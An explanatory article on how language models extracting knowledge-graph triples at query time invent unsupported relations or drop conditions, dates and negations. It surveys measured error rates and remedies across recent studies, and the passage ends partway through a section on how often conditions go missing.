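# Hallucinated relations and lost qualifiers in on-the-fly information extraction by language models, and how to check for them

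## What on-the-fly extraction does and the two errors to look for

Information extraction turns ordinary text into structured data that a program can store, search and combine. The output is often a list of short facts, such as who works for whom or which drug treats which disease. For decades people did this with hand-written patterns and purpose-trained classifiers, mostly to fill databases. Large language models can now do it from a written instruction, and fast enough that some question-answering systems use on-the-fly extraction, which means they extract facts from search results only after a user asks a question. The model can make two errors that are easy to miss. It may assert a relation that the text neither states nor implies (a hallucinated relation), or it may keep the relation but drop the condition, date or "not" that made it true (a lost qualifier).

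### Triples and qualifiers

The usual unit of extraction is the triple, a fact written as (subject, relation, object). Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) gives the example (Golden Gate Park, location, San Francisco). Under W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, the web's formal standard for such data, asserting a triple means claiming that the relation holds between the subject and the object. The triple has no slot for qualifiers such as "if" or "until". Joining many triples at the names they share produces a knowledge graph, in which the names are nodes, the relations are edges, and a program can follow the edges from one fact to the next.

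A language model needs little more than a prompt to extract triples from text. *Enoki* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, reprints a prompt that restricts the model to explicit information. Its worked example turns a sentence about Michael Jordan into two triples, (Michael Jordan, is, former basketball player) and (Michael Jordan, was born in, Brooklyn). The extraction prompt in *SAFE* (2026), a framework for verifying multi-step reasoning, has a stricter format, requiring a list in which every item has exactly three parts, subject, predicate and object. If the text attaches a condition to a fact, the model has to fit it into one of those parts or leave it out.

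Details of that sort are qualifiers. Wikidata, the public knowledge base that volunteers maintain, gives them a place of their own. George C. Scott's marriage to Colleen Dewhurst lasted from 1960 to 1965, and in the notation of Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, the fact looks roughly like this:

(George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst)[start: 1960, end: 1965]

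They counted qualifiers on about 332 million of Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements, or one in five. Some of these only add information, and a reader could delete them without making the statement wrong. Others restrict it: one German web address is IBM's official site only for Germany. From here on, "qualifier" means the restricting kind, a detail that limits when, where, for whom or on what condition a triple holds. (One in five is a fact about what volunteers typed into a database. Prose may well qualify its claims more often.)

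Dropping a qualifier can look so natural that a textbook does it in passing. Jurafsky and Martin take a sentence saying that doctors can use Doppler echocardiography to diagnose narrowing of a particular heart artery in patients with type 2 diabetes. They draw from it the relation that Doppler echocardiography diagnoses acquired stenosis, which omits both the artery and the diabetes. The omission does no harm in an example meant to show what a medical relation looks like, but it could if a system used that triple to answer a doctor's question.

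### From the question to the answer

Extraction of this kind is usually part of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model's training data doesn't include a client's files or yesterday's news, so for each question RAG searches an external collection of text and gives the model the results. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as generating from the query and the evidence together. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) broadly defines GraphRAG as RAG equipped with a graph. Here the graph consists of extracted triples, and the system may retrieve from it alone or together with passages. The graph helps because an answer often depends on facts scattered over several documents, and the graph links them explicitly.

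With on-the-fly extraction the steps run in this order. The example question comes from Huang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Relink*.

1. A question arrives: where is the tomb of the painter of the Mona Lisa?
2. A retriever searches the collection and returns a few passages, on the painting and on Leonardo da Vinci's last years.
3. A language model reads the passages, usually with the question beside them, and writes triples: (Mona Lisa, painted by, da Vinci), (da Vinci, died in, Amboise), (da Vinci, buried in, Chapel of Saint-Hubert).
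4. The system selects the triples that help with this question. "Died in" is about the right man and still no use for finding a tomb, so it should go.
5. A language model receives the question and the selected triples, and writes the answer.

Real systems differ from this outline. *MedJudgeRAG* (Seo, Cho and Kim, 2026) trains a single model to extract relations and then answer medical exam questions in one pass. Its relation records have more than three parts, including a description and the numbers of the supporting documents, and the model may return an empty graph when the documents are irrelevant. Systems also differ in what they give the model at the last step. Relink includes the sentence behind each triple. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, restrict the answering model to the triples in the graph, so it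 cannot recover at step 5 a condition lost at step 3.

### Building the graph in advance, or on demand

Most GraphRAG systems extract information long before anyone asks a question. HippoRAG, for example, converts a whole collection into triples, stores them, and looks up the relevant neighbourhood of the graph when a query comes in. Tang and colleagues observe that every indexing method in their review, including graphs, fixes its structure before the first query arrives, when it is too early to tell whether that structure is a good choice.

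The Mona Lisa question shows how that choice can fail. In Huang and colleagues' example, the stored graph contains "died in" but lacks "buried in", so a system that can only follow stored edges reaches Amboise. Relink keeps a stored graph as a backbone and adds a pool of entity pairs that occur together in the text more often than chance would predict but have no relation written between them yet. When a question arrives, a trained ranker scores the stored triples and the unlabelled pairs against each other. If the ranker picks a pair, a language model reads the question and the sentence the pair came from, then writes the relation.

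Relink is therefore a hybrid, and its results support that design more than doing everything at query time. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, its answers exactly matched the reference 55.8% of the time, against 49.8% for HippoRAG. Removing the relations written on demand lowered the score to 52.6%, and removing the stored graph lowered it to 48.6%.

*TAdaRAG*, by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, has the model classify the question, pick a suitable extraction template, and build the entire graph from the retrieved text. One of its examples asks for the 2020 myopia rate among lower-grade primary pupils in China. Ordinary RAG answers 35.6%, which is the figure for primary school pupils in general. TAdaRAG extracts the entry ("20.7%", Number, "for lower-grade primary students") and answers correctly. The entry consists of a name, a type and a free-text description,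 so it is not strictly a triple, and Seo and colleagues point out that TAdaRAG represents only entities explicitly. The qualifier is kept in the description.

The main advantage of extraction at query time is that the extractor can use the question to choose which relations to look for, such as "buried in" when the question is about a tomb. It also works on new text. Zhang and colleagues tested TAdaRAG on questions about current affairs, using documents taken directly from a news search engine. A graph built a month earlier would lack the information those questions were about. They also acknowledge that building graphs on demand adds computation.

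Writing out a graph before reasoning does not always improve the answer. Seo and colleagues tested two models with and without this step, and accuracy was higher without it in 19 of 20 settings, partly because some graphs ran so long that the model never reached an answer. Both models were small (7 and 8 billion parameters), so the result may not apply to the much stronger models now in use. Training on graphs did help the two models, even when they later wrote none.

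Query-time extraction leaves no time for human review. When triples are stored in a graph, a person can check them first. *A2RAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional arrangement in which the system proposes new triples with pointers to their sources, and a human reviewer approves or rejects each one before it enters the knowledge base. A triple written at query time may exist for only a few seconds between a search and an answer, too briefly for anyone to review it. A single error does less damage, because it affects one answer, while a bad stored triple could affect thousands. But nobody corrects the error, so the next similar question can produce it again. Any check therefore has to be automatic and quick. One candidate is chain-of-verification, in which a model writes questions to test its own draft and then revises it.

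### Bank A and its two faulty triples

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a compliance rule, and it is short enough to carry around:

Bank A may execute high-leverage trades in Region X, provided daily volatility stays below 2.0%.

The extractor works from this source text. A good record of it would be (Bank A, may execute high-leverage trades in, Region X)[condition: daily volatility below 2.0%]. Here are two bad ones.

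| Extracted triple | What is wrong | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) | Lost qualifier: the volatility condition is missing | Liu and colleagues |
| (Bank A, headquartered in, Region X) | Hallucinated relation: the sentence contains nothing about a head office | Made up for illustration |

Liu and colleagues call the general pattern behind (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) "extraction loss" and attribute it to pipelines that are designed to produce clean triples and so discard whatever does not fit on an edge. Their graph is built in advance, but the example also applies to extraction at query time, because in both cases the condition is lost when a model compresses a sentence into three slots. The triple also leaves out the high-leverage trades. A compliance officer who asks on a day of 3% volatility whether Bank A may make such a trade in Region X could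 get a "yes" based on the triple, although the rule does not permit it.

The headquarters triple has a different error: the sentence doesn't state that relation. It looks plausible because both names are in the sentence and banks do have headquarters in regions. Extractors often produce such relations when the right output is "no relation", according to *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025).

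The two errors need different searches. A checker can catch the headquarters triple by looking in the source text for words that support it and finding none. The same search mostly succeeds for the "permitted in" triple, because the source mentions Bank A, Region X and a permission connecting them. To catch that error, the checker has to start from the source sentence and look for what the triple left out. A check that only goes from the triple to the source can be very good at finding hallucinated relations and still miss lost qualifiers.

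### Faithful and true

A triple is faithful if its source text supports it and true if it matches the world, and it can easily be one without the other. If Bank A has its head office in Region X, then (Bank A, headquartered in, Region X) is true, but it is still a hallucinated relation because the model did not get it from the sentence. If the regulator cut the limit to 1.5% last week and the retrieved document is a month old, the full record, including its condition, is faithful to the document but no longer true.

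The permission triple is a little harder to classify. "Permitted, provided that" does not imply "permitted", so the triple is strictly unfaithful, but a lenient checker, human or machine, might well pass it as a fair summary. Leniency is easier to justify for the George C. Scott triple, because he was married to Colleen Dewhurst and the missing dates mislead only someone who reads the triple as current. How much a lost qualifier matters depends on what the user will ask.

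Some systems aim directly for truth. Wu and colleagues have the model first write triples from memory, then correct and extend them using Wikipedia and Google. The initial triples can't be checked for faithfulness because they have no source text. With the model Llama 4 Scout, adding the outside sources raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 14.1% to 37.1%. When triples do come from a passage, it makes sense to check faithfulness first, because the check needs no further search and a user who sees the passage cited next to the answer will assume that it supports the answer.

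### Precision and recall on a handful of triples

Precision and recall measure how well an extractor does. Precision is the share of the triples it produced that are correct. Recall is the share of the triples it should have produced that it did produce. Calculating either requires a reference list of correct triples, which people normally write by hand.

To extend the example with invented facts, suppose the passage about Bank A supports three triples: the trading permission with its condition, (Bank A, subsidiary of, Group B) and (Bank A, reports to, Regulator C). The extractor returns the two about Group B and Regulator C, plus the two faulty ones from the table. Two of its four triples are correct, so precision is 2/4, or 50%. It found two of the three supported triples, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. People often combine precision and recall into F1, which is twice their product divided by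 their sum, here about 0.57.

If the scorer ignores qualifiers, (Bank A, permitted in, Region X) counts as a match for the trading permission. Precision rises to 75%, recall to 100%, and F1 from 0.57 to 0.86, even though the extractor's output is the same. An evaluation that compares only subject, relation and object cannot detect a lost qualifier, so a good score on it is no evidence that the extractor kept the conditions.

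A verifier is whatever decides if a triple is kept, repaired or dropped, and the same few triples show how its decisions affect precision and recall. If it drops both faulty triples, precision rises to 100% but recall stays at 67%, because the trading permission is still missing. If it drops the headquarters triple and restores the volatility condition to the other faulty triple, both figures reach 100%. If it drops both faulty triples and the correct one about Group B, precision is still 100% but recall falls to 33%. Dropping a correct triple is called a false rejection, and precision alone doesn't reveal it.

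Precision is easier to measure than recall. Jurafsky and Martin explain that when a system extracts relations of any kind from a large body of text, a person can estimate precision by checking a random sample of the output, but can't measure recall directly because nobody has listed everything the text contains. Extraction at query time covers only a few passages, so making such a list is feasible. The list has to contain only the facts needed to answer the question, together with their conditions, because an extractor is right to leave out Group B when the question is about trading limits.

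## Why extractors assert relations the text does not state

The relation in (Bank A, headquartered in, Region X) did not come from the passage. It may have come from the wording of the task, from two names that usually appear together, or from a fact the model learned in training. Sometimes the passage does link the two entities, but the model reverses the link or swaps it for a similar one. These causes overlap, and a single bad triple is rarely enough to tell which one produced it. The cause still matters because a better prompt can stop pushing the model to answer but can't remove facts the model learned in training.

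### Pressure to answer

A common way to set up relation extraction is to give the model a sentence, two entities and a list of relation labels, and ask which label fits. If the list has no "none of these" option, the model can only answer by choosing a relation, even when the sentence doesn't state one between the two entities.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured this pressure using form fields instead of relations. Thirteen models read a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies, and had to report how people were reacting. When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it declined to guess in 98% of trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required sentiment field, it made up a sentiment in all 40 trials. It made up none when the form allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value. Even with that option, all nine open-weight models still made up answers in 60 to 100% of trials.

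The type of field mattered too. In a second test, on support tickets without call transcripts, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in 20 of 20 trials, choosing from a fixed list. It never invented a customer quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text box. Relation labels usually come from a fixed list, so the model can't add that kind of caveat.

Asking for a set number of results has a similar effect. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open-weight models documents that held fewer items than the output format specified. Stating a minimum, without enforcing it, raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. When an email contained one request and the format specified at least three, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". The study tested lists of items, not triples,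 but asking for ten triples from a passage with four facts seems likely to cause the same kind of failure.

### Familiar pairs and familiar facts

Some names go together so often that a model stops needing the sentence. Yang, Feng and colleagues illustrate this in *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* with two standard language-processing tasks, part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition. A model had picked up from an example in its prompt that the two tasks go with the label COMPARE. It then gave that label to a sentence about applying a method to one task instead of the other, where the correct label was NO-RELATION. (The words "instead of" do set the two tasks against each other, so some readers might side with the model. Benchmark labels contain plenty of close calls like this.)

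Benchmarks can encourage extractors to assert relations that the text does not state. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (2025) describes widely used datasets in which the entity names alone are often enough to predict the label, so a model can score well without using the context. For instance, the names of a person and a university suggest that the person has a degree from that university.

Knowledge from training causes errors that are harder to notice, because the triple may well be true. Suppose a passage about museums mentions Marie Curie and Warsaw but not her birth. A model may still write (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), which is true but not faithful to the passage. The automated judge in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) is prompted to accept paraphrase and strict inference from the passage, and to class a triple as hallucinated if it is true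 but supported only by outside knowledge.

The habit does more harm when the passage contradicts what the model learned. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports tests of the reverse task, in which models turn triples into sentences. One triple gave Austria a deliberately nonsensical short name. The model left it out and wrote that the country's official name is the Republic of Austria. An extractor with the same habit could read a news story about a new chief executive and record the previous one's name.

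Every extractor needs some outside knowledge. As *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) points out, "Idaho businesswoman" links a person to a place only for a reader who knows that Idaho is a place. The same paper discusses a sentence about a man who was "sent to Cuba as a spy". The dataset labels the relation between the man and Cuba "place lived", so the model's answer of "None" counted as an error, although a strict judge of faithfulness would probably have accepted it.

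### Reversed relations and near misses

The invented passage about Bank A included the triple (Bank A, subsidiary of, Group B). If the two names are swapped, every word still has support in the source, but the ownership is reversed. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports a manual review of 50 errors that found this type of mistake with places, where the model confused a region with something it contains.

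Causes and effects are just as easy to swap. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents DualGraph, a research agent that extracts a graph from web pages while it plans and writes a report. It once recorded that media misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in the Middle East and North Africa exacerbates legal barriers for transgender people. The causality was the other way round, and the system changed "exacerbates" to "results from" after further searching. Both versions sound plausible, so a model that misreads the sentence's grammar can't detect the error from the meaning.

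In other cases the passage supports a weaker or different link. *LexRel* (2025), a benchmark built from Chinese civil cases, finds that models often turn ordinary social ties, which carry no legal rights or duties, into formal legal relations. A model could make the same mistake with the Bank A rule. Somebody evidently controls what the bank may trade, and (Region X, regulates, Bank A) is a reasonable guess, but the sentence doesn't identify the regulator.

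A model can also correctly detect that two entities are related but name the wrong relation. This happened in one of the 50 errors, where the model labeled Salzburg as a notable work of Mozart's when the reference label was place of birth. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026) calls such errors "wrong relations" and reserves "spurious relations" for pairs that have no relation. Wrong relations were the rarest type of error for every model it tested, and the more common types came from misjudging whether any relation existed.

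### The DEPTH study

Yang and colleagues measured that judgement directly and built a method, DEPTH, to improve it. They define the hallucination rate as the share of NO-RELATION pairs to which the model assigns some relation:

HR = FN / (TP + FN)

Here TP is the number of unrelated pairs the model correctly labels NO-RELATION, and FN is the number it labels with a relation. The rate is therefore one minus the model's recall on the NO-RELATION class.

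They started with SciERC, a set of computer science abstracts with seven relation types, such as USED-FOR and PART-OF. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigned a relation to 1,430 of 1,475 unrelated pairs, a hallucination rate of 96.9%. The prompt was short, but it told the model to respond with NO-RELATION if no relationship existed.

The counts suggest that the model assigned relations to unrelated pairs. When the researchers added these pairs to the test, the number of correct relations stayed about the same (361 before, 377 after), while the number of incorrect ones rose from 576 to 1,955. EVALUATE-FOR accounted for 851 of the incorrect relations, so the model may have used it as a default when nothing else fitted.

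The 96.9% figure comes from a fairly small Qwen model from 2024 with a minimal prompt, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the rate for language models. The model was also bad at this label set in general, choosing the right label for only 38.5% of the pairs that did have a relation. Size alone didn't solve the problem, since the 72-billion-parameter version still scored 86.9% with the same prompt.

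DEPTH works as follows.

1. A parser maps the grammar of the sentence as a tree, linking each word to the word it depends on. For each pair of entities, a program then finds the shortest path between them. In a long sentence about improving the accuracy of a term aggregation system, the path from "methodology" to "accuracy" runs through the single word "improve".
2. The language model rewrites the sentence around that path. The example becomes "This paper proposes a new methodology to improve accuracy."
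3. The model reads the short sentence, with a description of the path, and picks a relation or NO-RELATION.
4. When every pair in the sentence has a label, the model goes back to the full sentence and its grammar with all the labels beside it. It looks for relations it missed, labels that contradict each other and labels it got wrong, and then confirms, corrects or adds.

Step 2 would be risky for the Bank A rule because the shortest path between the bank and the region leaves out the volatility condition.

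The extractor has had extra training with a second model, called a reward model. The reward model learns to score answers from examples of right and wrong labels, and the extractor then learns to produce answers that score well. Reward models tend to pick up irrelevant preferences, such as for longer answers. To guard against this, Yang and colleagues gave their reward model only the task, the short sentence, the two entities, the path and the chosen label, and withheld the explanation that came with the label.

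The tests of DEPTH covered eight benchmarks. Four use news text (TACRED, two revised versions of it, and NYT11), two use scientific text (SciERC and FOBIE), one is about drug interactions (DDI), and one is general (SemEval). Qwen2.5-14B's average hallucination rate fell from 80.7% with the short prompt to 7.9% with DEPTH, where it ranged from 2.6% on one revised version of TACRED to 13.5% on NYT11. The best competing method, a model fine-tuned for many kinds of extraction, averaged 18.4%.

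On SciERC, the researchers removed one part at a time:

| Version of DEPTH | Hallucination rate on SciERC |
|---|---|
| Complete | 12.6% |
| Without the final review of all labels (step 4) | 15.1% |
| Without the grammar-based simplification (steps 1 and 2) | 21.9% |
| Without the restricted reward model | 31.4% |

The reward model made the largest difference. Qwen scored the same 31.4% after ordinary reward training with neither simplification nor review, so those two parts may do little for this rate without the better reward model. The final review is the part most like chain-of-verification, since the model rechecks its own output, and it lowered the rate by only 2.5 points. The review prompt includes the earlier label and an instruction to confirm it unless the model is highly confident of a correction, which probably limits how many errors the review can catch.

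DEPTH also misses relations, and about a fifth of the SciERC pairs it labelled NO-RELATION did have one. Training also takes a long time for a system that has to answer arbitrary questions. For each benchmark, it took on average 3.6 hours for the reward model and four and a half days for the extractor, on eight GPUs. Sharing one model between two benchmarks in the same field worked well, but a question-answering system often has no fixed label set to train on.

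### Why measured rates run from 97% to under 1%

Shi and colleagues report a very different figure. They examined all 6,014 triples that DualGraph extracted in the first round of 100 research tasks and found that 2.4% were anomalous. In the largest group, 1.48% of all triples, the relation was connected to the evidence but not directly stated in it. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted the direction or meaning. All three groups fit the definition of a hallucinated relation. Only seven of the anomalous triples influenced a search before the system corrected them.

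Part of the gap comes from different denominators. Yang and colleagues divide by the number of unrelated pairs, whereas Shi and colleagues divide by the number of triples the system wrote. If we recalculate Qwen's SciERC results the second way, 1,430 of the 2,332 relations it asserted joined unrelated pairs, so 61% of its output was hallucinated. That is still about 25 times DualGraph's rate.

Much of the rest probably comes from the difference in tasks. Qwen had to judge every pair, including pairs that no one would think to connect. DualGraph's extractor could choose which relations to write, and was prompted to include only the most important ones, each directly supported by a numbered piece of evidence. A model that can skip hard cases will make fewer errors on them. The audit doesn't measure recall, so it can't show how many supported relations the extractor left out.

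The models differ as well, since DualGraph runs on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models* (Aguda, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on a task closer to Yang's, using pairs that the datasets label as unrelated and a fixed list of options. GPT-4 hallucinated a relation for 14 to 15% of the pairs in TACRED, where Qwen2.5-14B's rate with the short prompt was 55.6%. That comparison is rough because the scoring isn't identical to Yang's. On REFinD, which consists of company filings, GPT-4's rate was about 0.05%, which is lower than its TACRED rate by a factor of more than 200, even though the model and method were the same.

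Papers define errors differently, even when they share the word "hallucination". *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) counts a relation as hallucinated if it isn't on the permitted list. In the paper's example, a report states that investing activities largely drove a company's net cash. "Driven by" counts as a hallucination even though it is in the text, while an unsupported relation with a permitted name would pass. The rule therefore measures whether the model kept to the label set. In *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026), a model was penalized for being too specific. The text describes one molecule binding to another, and the model answered "Bind", but the reference label was the vaguer "Association".

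Some answers counted as errors may be correct. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* found that models detected valid relations that the dataset had left unlabelled. This could affect NYT11 in particular, because it was labelled by matching newspaper text to a database. A relation missing from the database can be labelled NO-RELATION even if the article states it. Qwen's hallucination rate on NYT11 was 100%, but some of those answers may have been right.

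The choice of judge matters too. SciERC comes with reference labels, but Shi and colleagues don't identify who or what judged the DualGraph triples. They compared the triples with evidence that included summaries a language model had written from the web pages, so a mistake in a summary would not count against a triple that repeated it.

In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026) manually compared 64 relations extracted by GPT-5 with the passages it cited. Two relations had no basis in the passage, six distorted it, for example by shifting the sense of the relation or dropping a condition, and five were too general. Half the sample came from cases where the graph had failed to support a known fact, although such failures made up only 8.6% of all cases. Weighting for this gives about 0.5% invented relations and 7% distorted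 ones, but the sample is too small for either estimate to be very reliable. Counting distorted relations as hallucinations raises the estimated hallucination rate from about 0.5% to about 7.5%.

For models released in 2026, the closest measurements come from *FIRME* (Zhang, Gao and Shiao, 2026), a system that extracts relations from investor calls and company earnings calls and requires a quotation for each one. *FIRME* counts a relation as hallucinated if the quotation isn't in the source or if the target entity isn't in the quotation. By this measure, the hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.3% on investor calls and 7.4% on earnings calls, and for GPT-5.4-mini it was 6.6% and 5.9%. The extractor from the original GraphRAG software, running on GPT-5.4-mini, had a rate of 11.5% on the earnings calls. The measure doesn't check whether the quotation states the relation. A genuine quotation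 that mentions Bank A and Region X would pass as support for the claim that Bank A has its head office in Region X, so the true rate of hallucinated relations could be higher.

*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) applies a similar test to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Excluding text about tables and figures, between 0.6% and 1.4% of the model's supporting passages did not match the document, depending on how close a match the researchers required.

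| Study | Model | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, short prompt | An unrelated SciERC pair receives a relation | 96.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B with DEPTH | The same, averaged over eight benchmarks | 7.9% |
| Aguda and colleagues | GPT-4 | An unsupported relation for a pair labelled unrelated | about 0.05% (REFinD), 14–15% (TACRED) |
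| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 | The evidence does not directly state the triple | 2.4% |
| Abolhasani and colleagues | GPT-5 | The relation has no basis in the cited passage | 2 of 64 |
| Zhang and colleagues (FIRME) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Quotation or target entity not found | 3.3% and 7.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues (FIRME) | GPT-5.4-mini | Quotation or target entity not found | 5.9% and 6.6% |

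Nobody in this group has run Yang's test on a 2026 model, so it is unknown how often a current model assigns a relation to an unrelated pair. A few per cent is a reasonable working estimate for free extraction with a strong model. If the rate is 3% and errors are independent, a set of 20 triples would contain at least one bad triple nearly half the time.

### What prompts and label sets can prevent

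The simplest precaution is to include "no relation" among the permitted answers. This worked perfectly for GPT-5.5 in Usman's sentiment test but almost not at all for Qwen2.5-14B on SciERC, so anyone relying on it should first measure how often their model uses that answer. Telling the model not to guess is even less effective if the output format requires an answer. Usman added such an instruction to a form with required fields, and four of the six models tested did not follow it.

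Yang and colleagues also found that a more detailed prompt reduced hallucination in Qwen2.5-14B without any extra training. The prompt defined each relation, told the model to answer NO-RELATION unless there was clear evidence, and gave ten worked examples. The average hallucination rate fell from 80.7% to 53.6%. The 72-billion-parameter model improved more, from 86.9% to 33.4% on SciERC. The experiment tested all the additions together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

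Output formats should not require a minimum number of triples. If a minimum is unavoidable, allowing blank entries helps only partly. In Barali and Paudel's tests, an "N/A" option reduced the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0% when the software enforced the minimum. An instruction that fewer items were acceptable removed the padding on average, but the model then missed more real items. Automatic retries can increase padding. Many software libraries return an output to the model with an error message if it breaks the format, and with Qwen3.5-9B this raised the share of padded lists from 10% to 69%. A pipeline that rejects an empty list of triples and prompts the model again may therefore be causing it to hallucinate relations.

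The labels can also make a model omit relations that the text does state. Aguda and colleagues found that models often identify a real relation but answer NO_RELATION because no label fits it. In one case the model's reasoning gave "owner of" or "shareholder of" as better descriptions, but neither was an option, so the fact was missing from the output. An extra field in which the model can write a relation in its own words would keep some of these facts, but not all, because GPT-4 often did not answer with a relation of its own even when the prompt allowed new ones.

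Many extractors now have to supply a supporting quotation with each triple. This probably discourages pure invention, though none of the studies that required quotations also ran the same extractor without them. The quotation does give a checker a short piece of text to read. Checking only that the quotation exists isn't enough, since about half of the padding in Barali and Paudel's lists would have passed that test. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) therefore uses two checks to evaluate a simple extractor. An exact text search confirms that the quotation occurs in the source, and then a language model judges whether the quotation supports the extracted fact.

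## How qualifiers are lost in complex sentences, and how to keep them

A quotation can support every word of a triple and still include a condition that the triple omits, as with (Bank A, permitted in, Region X).

### Why three slots are too few

Liu and colleagues call this kind of omission "extraction loss" and report seeing it repeatedly in production systems, though they don't give a rate. In their experience, the graph usually connects the right things but lacks the conditions, thresholds, dates and exceptions that many users' questions depend on.

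The way programs use a graph creates pressure to drop qualifiers. A program joins two triples when they share a name, and groups them when they share a relation label. An extractor could put the whole rule into the label, as in (Bank A, may execute high-leverage trades while daily volatility is below 2.0% in, Region X), and the triple would be faithful. But hardly any other sentence would produce that label, so a search for everything that banks are "permitted" to do could miss it. Short labels make the graph better connected but leave no room for the condition.

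Many facts also involve more than two things. *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* (Khrouf, Fillastre and Correia, 2026) uses the sentence "In 2007, the first commercial flight of the Airbus A380 connected Singapore to Sydney", which links a year, an aircraft and two cities. If the extractor splits it into separate links, each link can be true but the combination is lost, because nothing distinguishes this flight from a Boeing 747 flight on the same route.

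In a complex sentence, one qualifier may apply to several facts. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses a sentence about Ronaldo, who played for the football club Corinthians and won two titles there. The club qualifies both titles, so an extractor that writes one triple per title has to copy the club into each. If it attaches the club only to the nearer title, the triple for the other title lacks that qualifier.

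Qualifiers can also disappear after extraction, because many systems replace the model's wording with a relation from a fixed list. *Better Later Than Sooner* (Loconte, Hospedales and Cornelio, 2026) describes a system that picks the listed relation closest in meaning and uses a language model to choose only when several are about equally close. The system assumes that triples with the same wording express the same relation. If the list has "causes" but not "may cause", a step like this could turn a possibility into a fact even though the extractor kept the qualifier.

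### What disappears

The table lists eight kinds of detail that an extractor can lose. Most of the source sentences are adapted from TriQua's instructions to its extractor. The gold sentence comes from *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and the Einstein sentence and its triple come from *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The vaccine sentence is made up. All the triples except the Einstein one are illustrations of what an extractor might write.

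| Lost detail | Source text | Bad triple |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. | (price of gold, could drop by, 20–50% or more) |
| Time | As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million. | (France, has population of, 64.5 million) |
| Quantity | Two doses of the vaccine protect against measles. | (vaccine, protects against, measles) |
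| Scope | Chalco holds a near monopoly on alumina refining in China. | (Chalco, holds a near monopoly on, alumina refining) |
| Exception | Data scientists often optimize convex functions with gradient descent, except in discrete state spaces. | (data scientists, optimize with gradient descent, convex functions) |
| Attribution | Critics described the movie as thrilling. | (movie, is, thrilling) |
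| Hedging | Paraxylene is potentially carcinogenic. | (paraxylene, is, carcinogenic) |
| Negation | Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity. | (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity) |

Lost hedges and attributions are easy to overlook because the triple still looks like a fair summary. Khrouf and colleagues describe extractors that oversimplify relations, turning uncertainties and hypotheses into established facts. If an extractor drops "potentially", for example, the graph no longer shows that the claim was uncertain.

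Of the eight qualifiers, negation is the most damaging to lose, because the triple then states the opposite of its source. The Einstein triple is therefore also a hallucinated relation. A check that only looks for matching words would accept it, because all its content words are in the source sentence. Zhuang and colleagues use it to illustrate the error and don't count how often extractors drop a "not".

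### When an omission is harmless

A simple test is whether the full sentence implies the shortened one. If Christopher Nolan directed *Inception* in 2010, then he directed it, so the triple is still true without the date. But "potentially carcinogenic" does not imply "carcinogenic", and a near monopoly in China does not imply one worldwide. Most of the triples in the table fail this test and are unfaithful to their source, while the *Inception* triple is only less informative.

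In an example from Zhuang and colleagues, "Rachel reluctantly agreed to go running with Phoebe", dropping "reluctantly" is harmless for most questions. Rachel did agree, so a triple without the word is still true. The omission matters only if somebody asks how she felt about it, and then the system has no answer, which is usually better than a false one.

A detail that can safely be dropped from a positive sentence may not be safe to drop from a negated one, because removing it usually makes the negated claim broader. "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the photoelectric effect" is still true when shortened to "Einstein won the Nobel Prize". But shortening "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity" to "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize" makes it false. An extractor that correctly keeps the "not" can therefore still produce a false triple by leaving out the reason.

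Whether a triple needs a date depends on the fact it records. A statement about a past event stays true without its date, but a population, a price or a job title changes. An undated triple about France's population will go out of date, and nothing in the triple will show it. If the retriever also returns an older document, the graph will contain two populations for France and no way to tell which is current.

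### How often conditions go missing

Liu, Zhang and colleagues made the most direct count. They asked GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B to answer 14 prompts from real users, then used SAFE, a 2024 fact-checking system, to split the answers into 451 facts, each a short sentence. Four people examined every fact.
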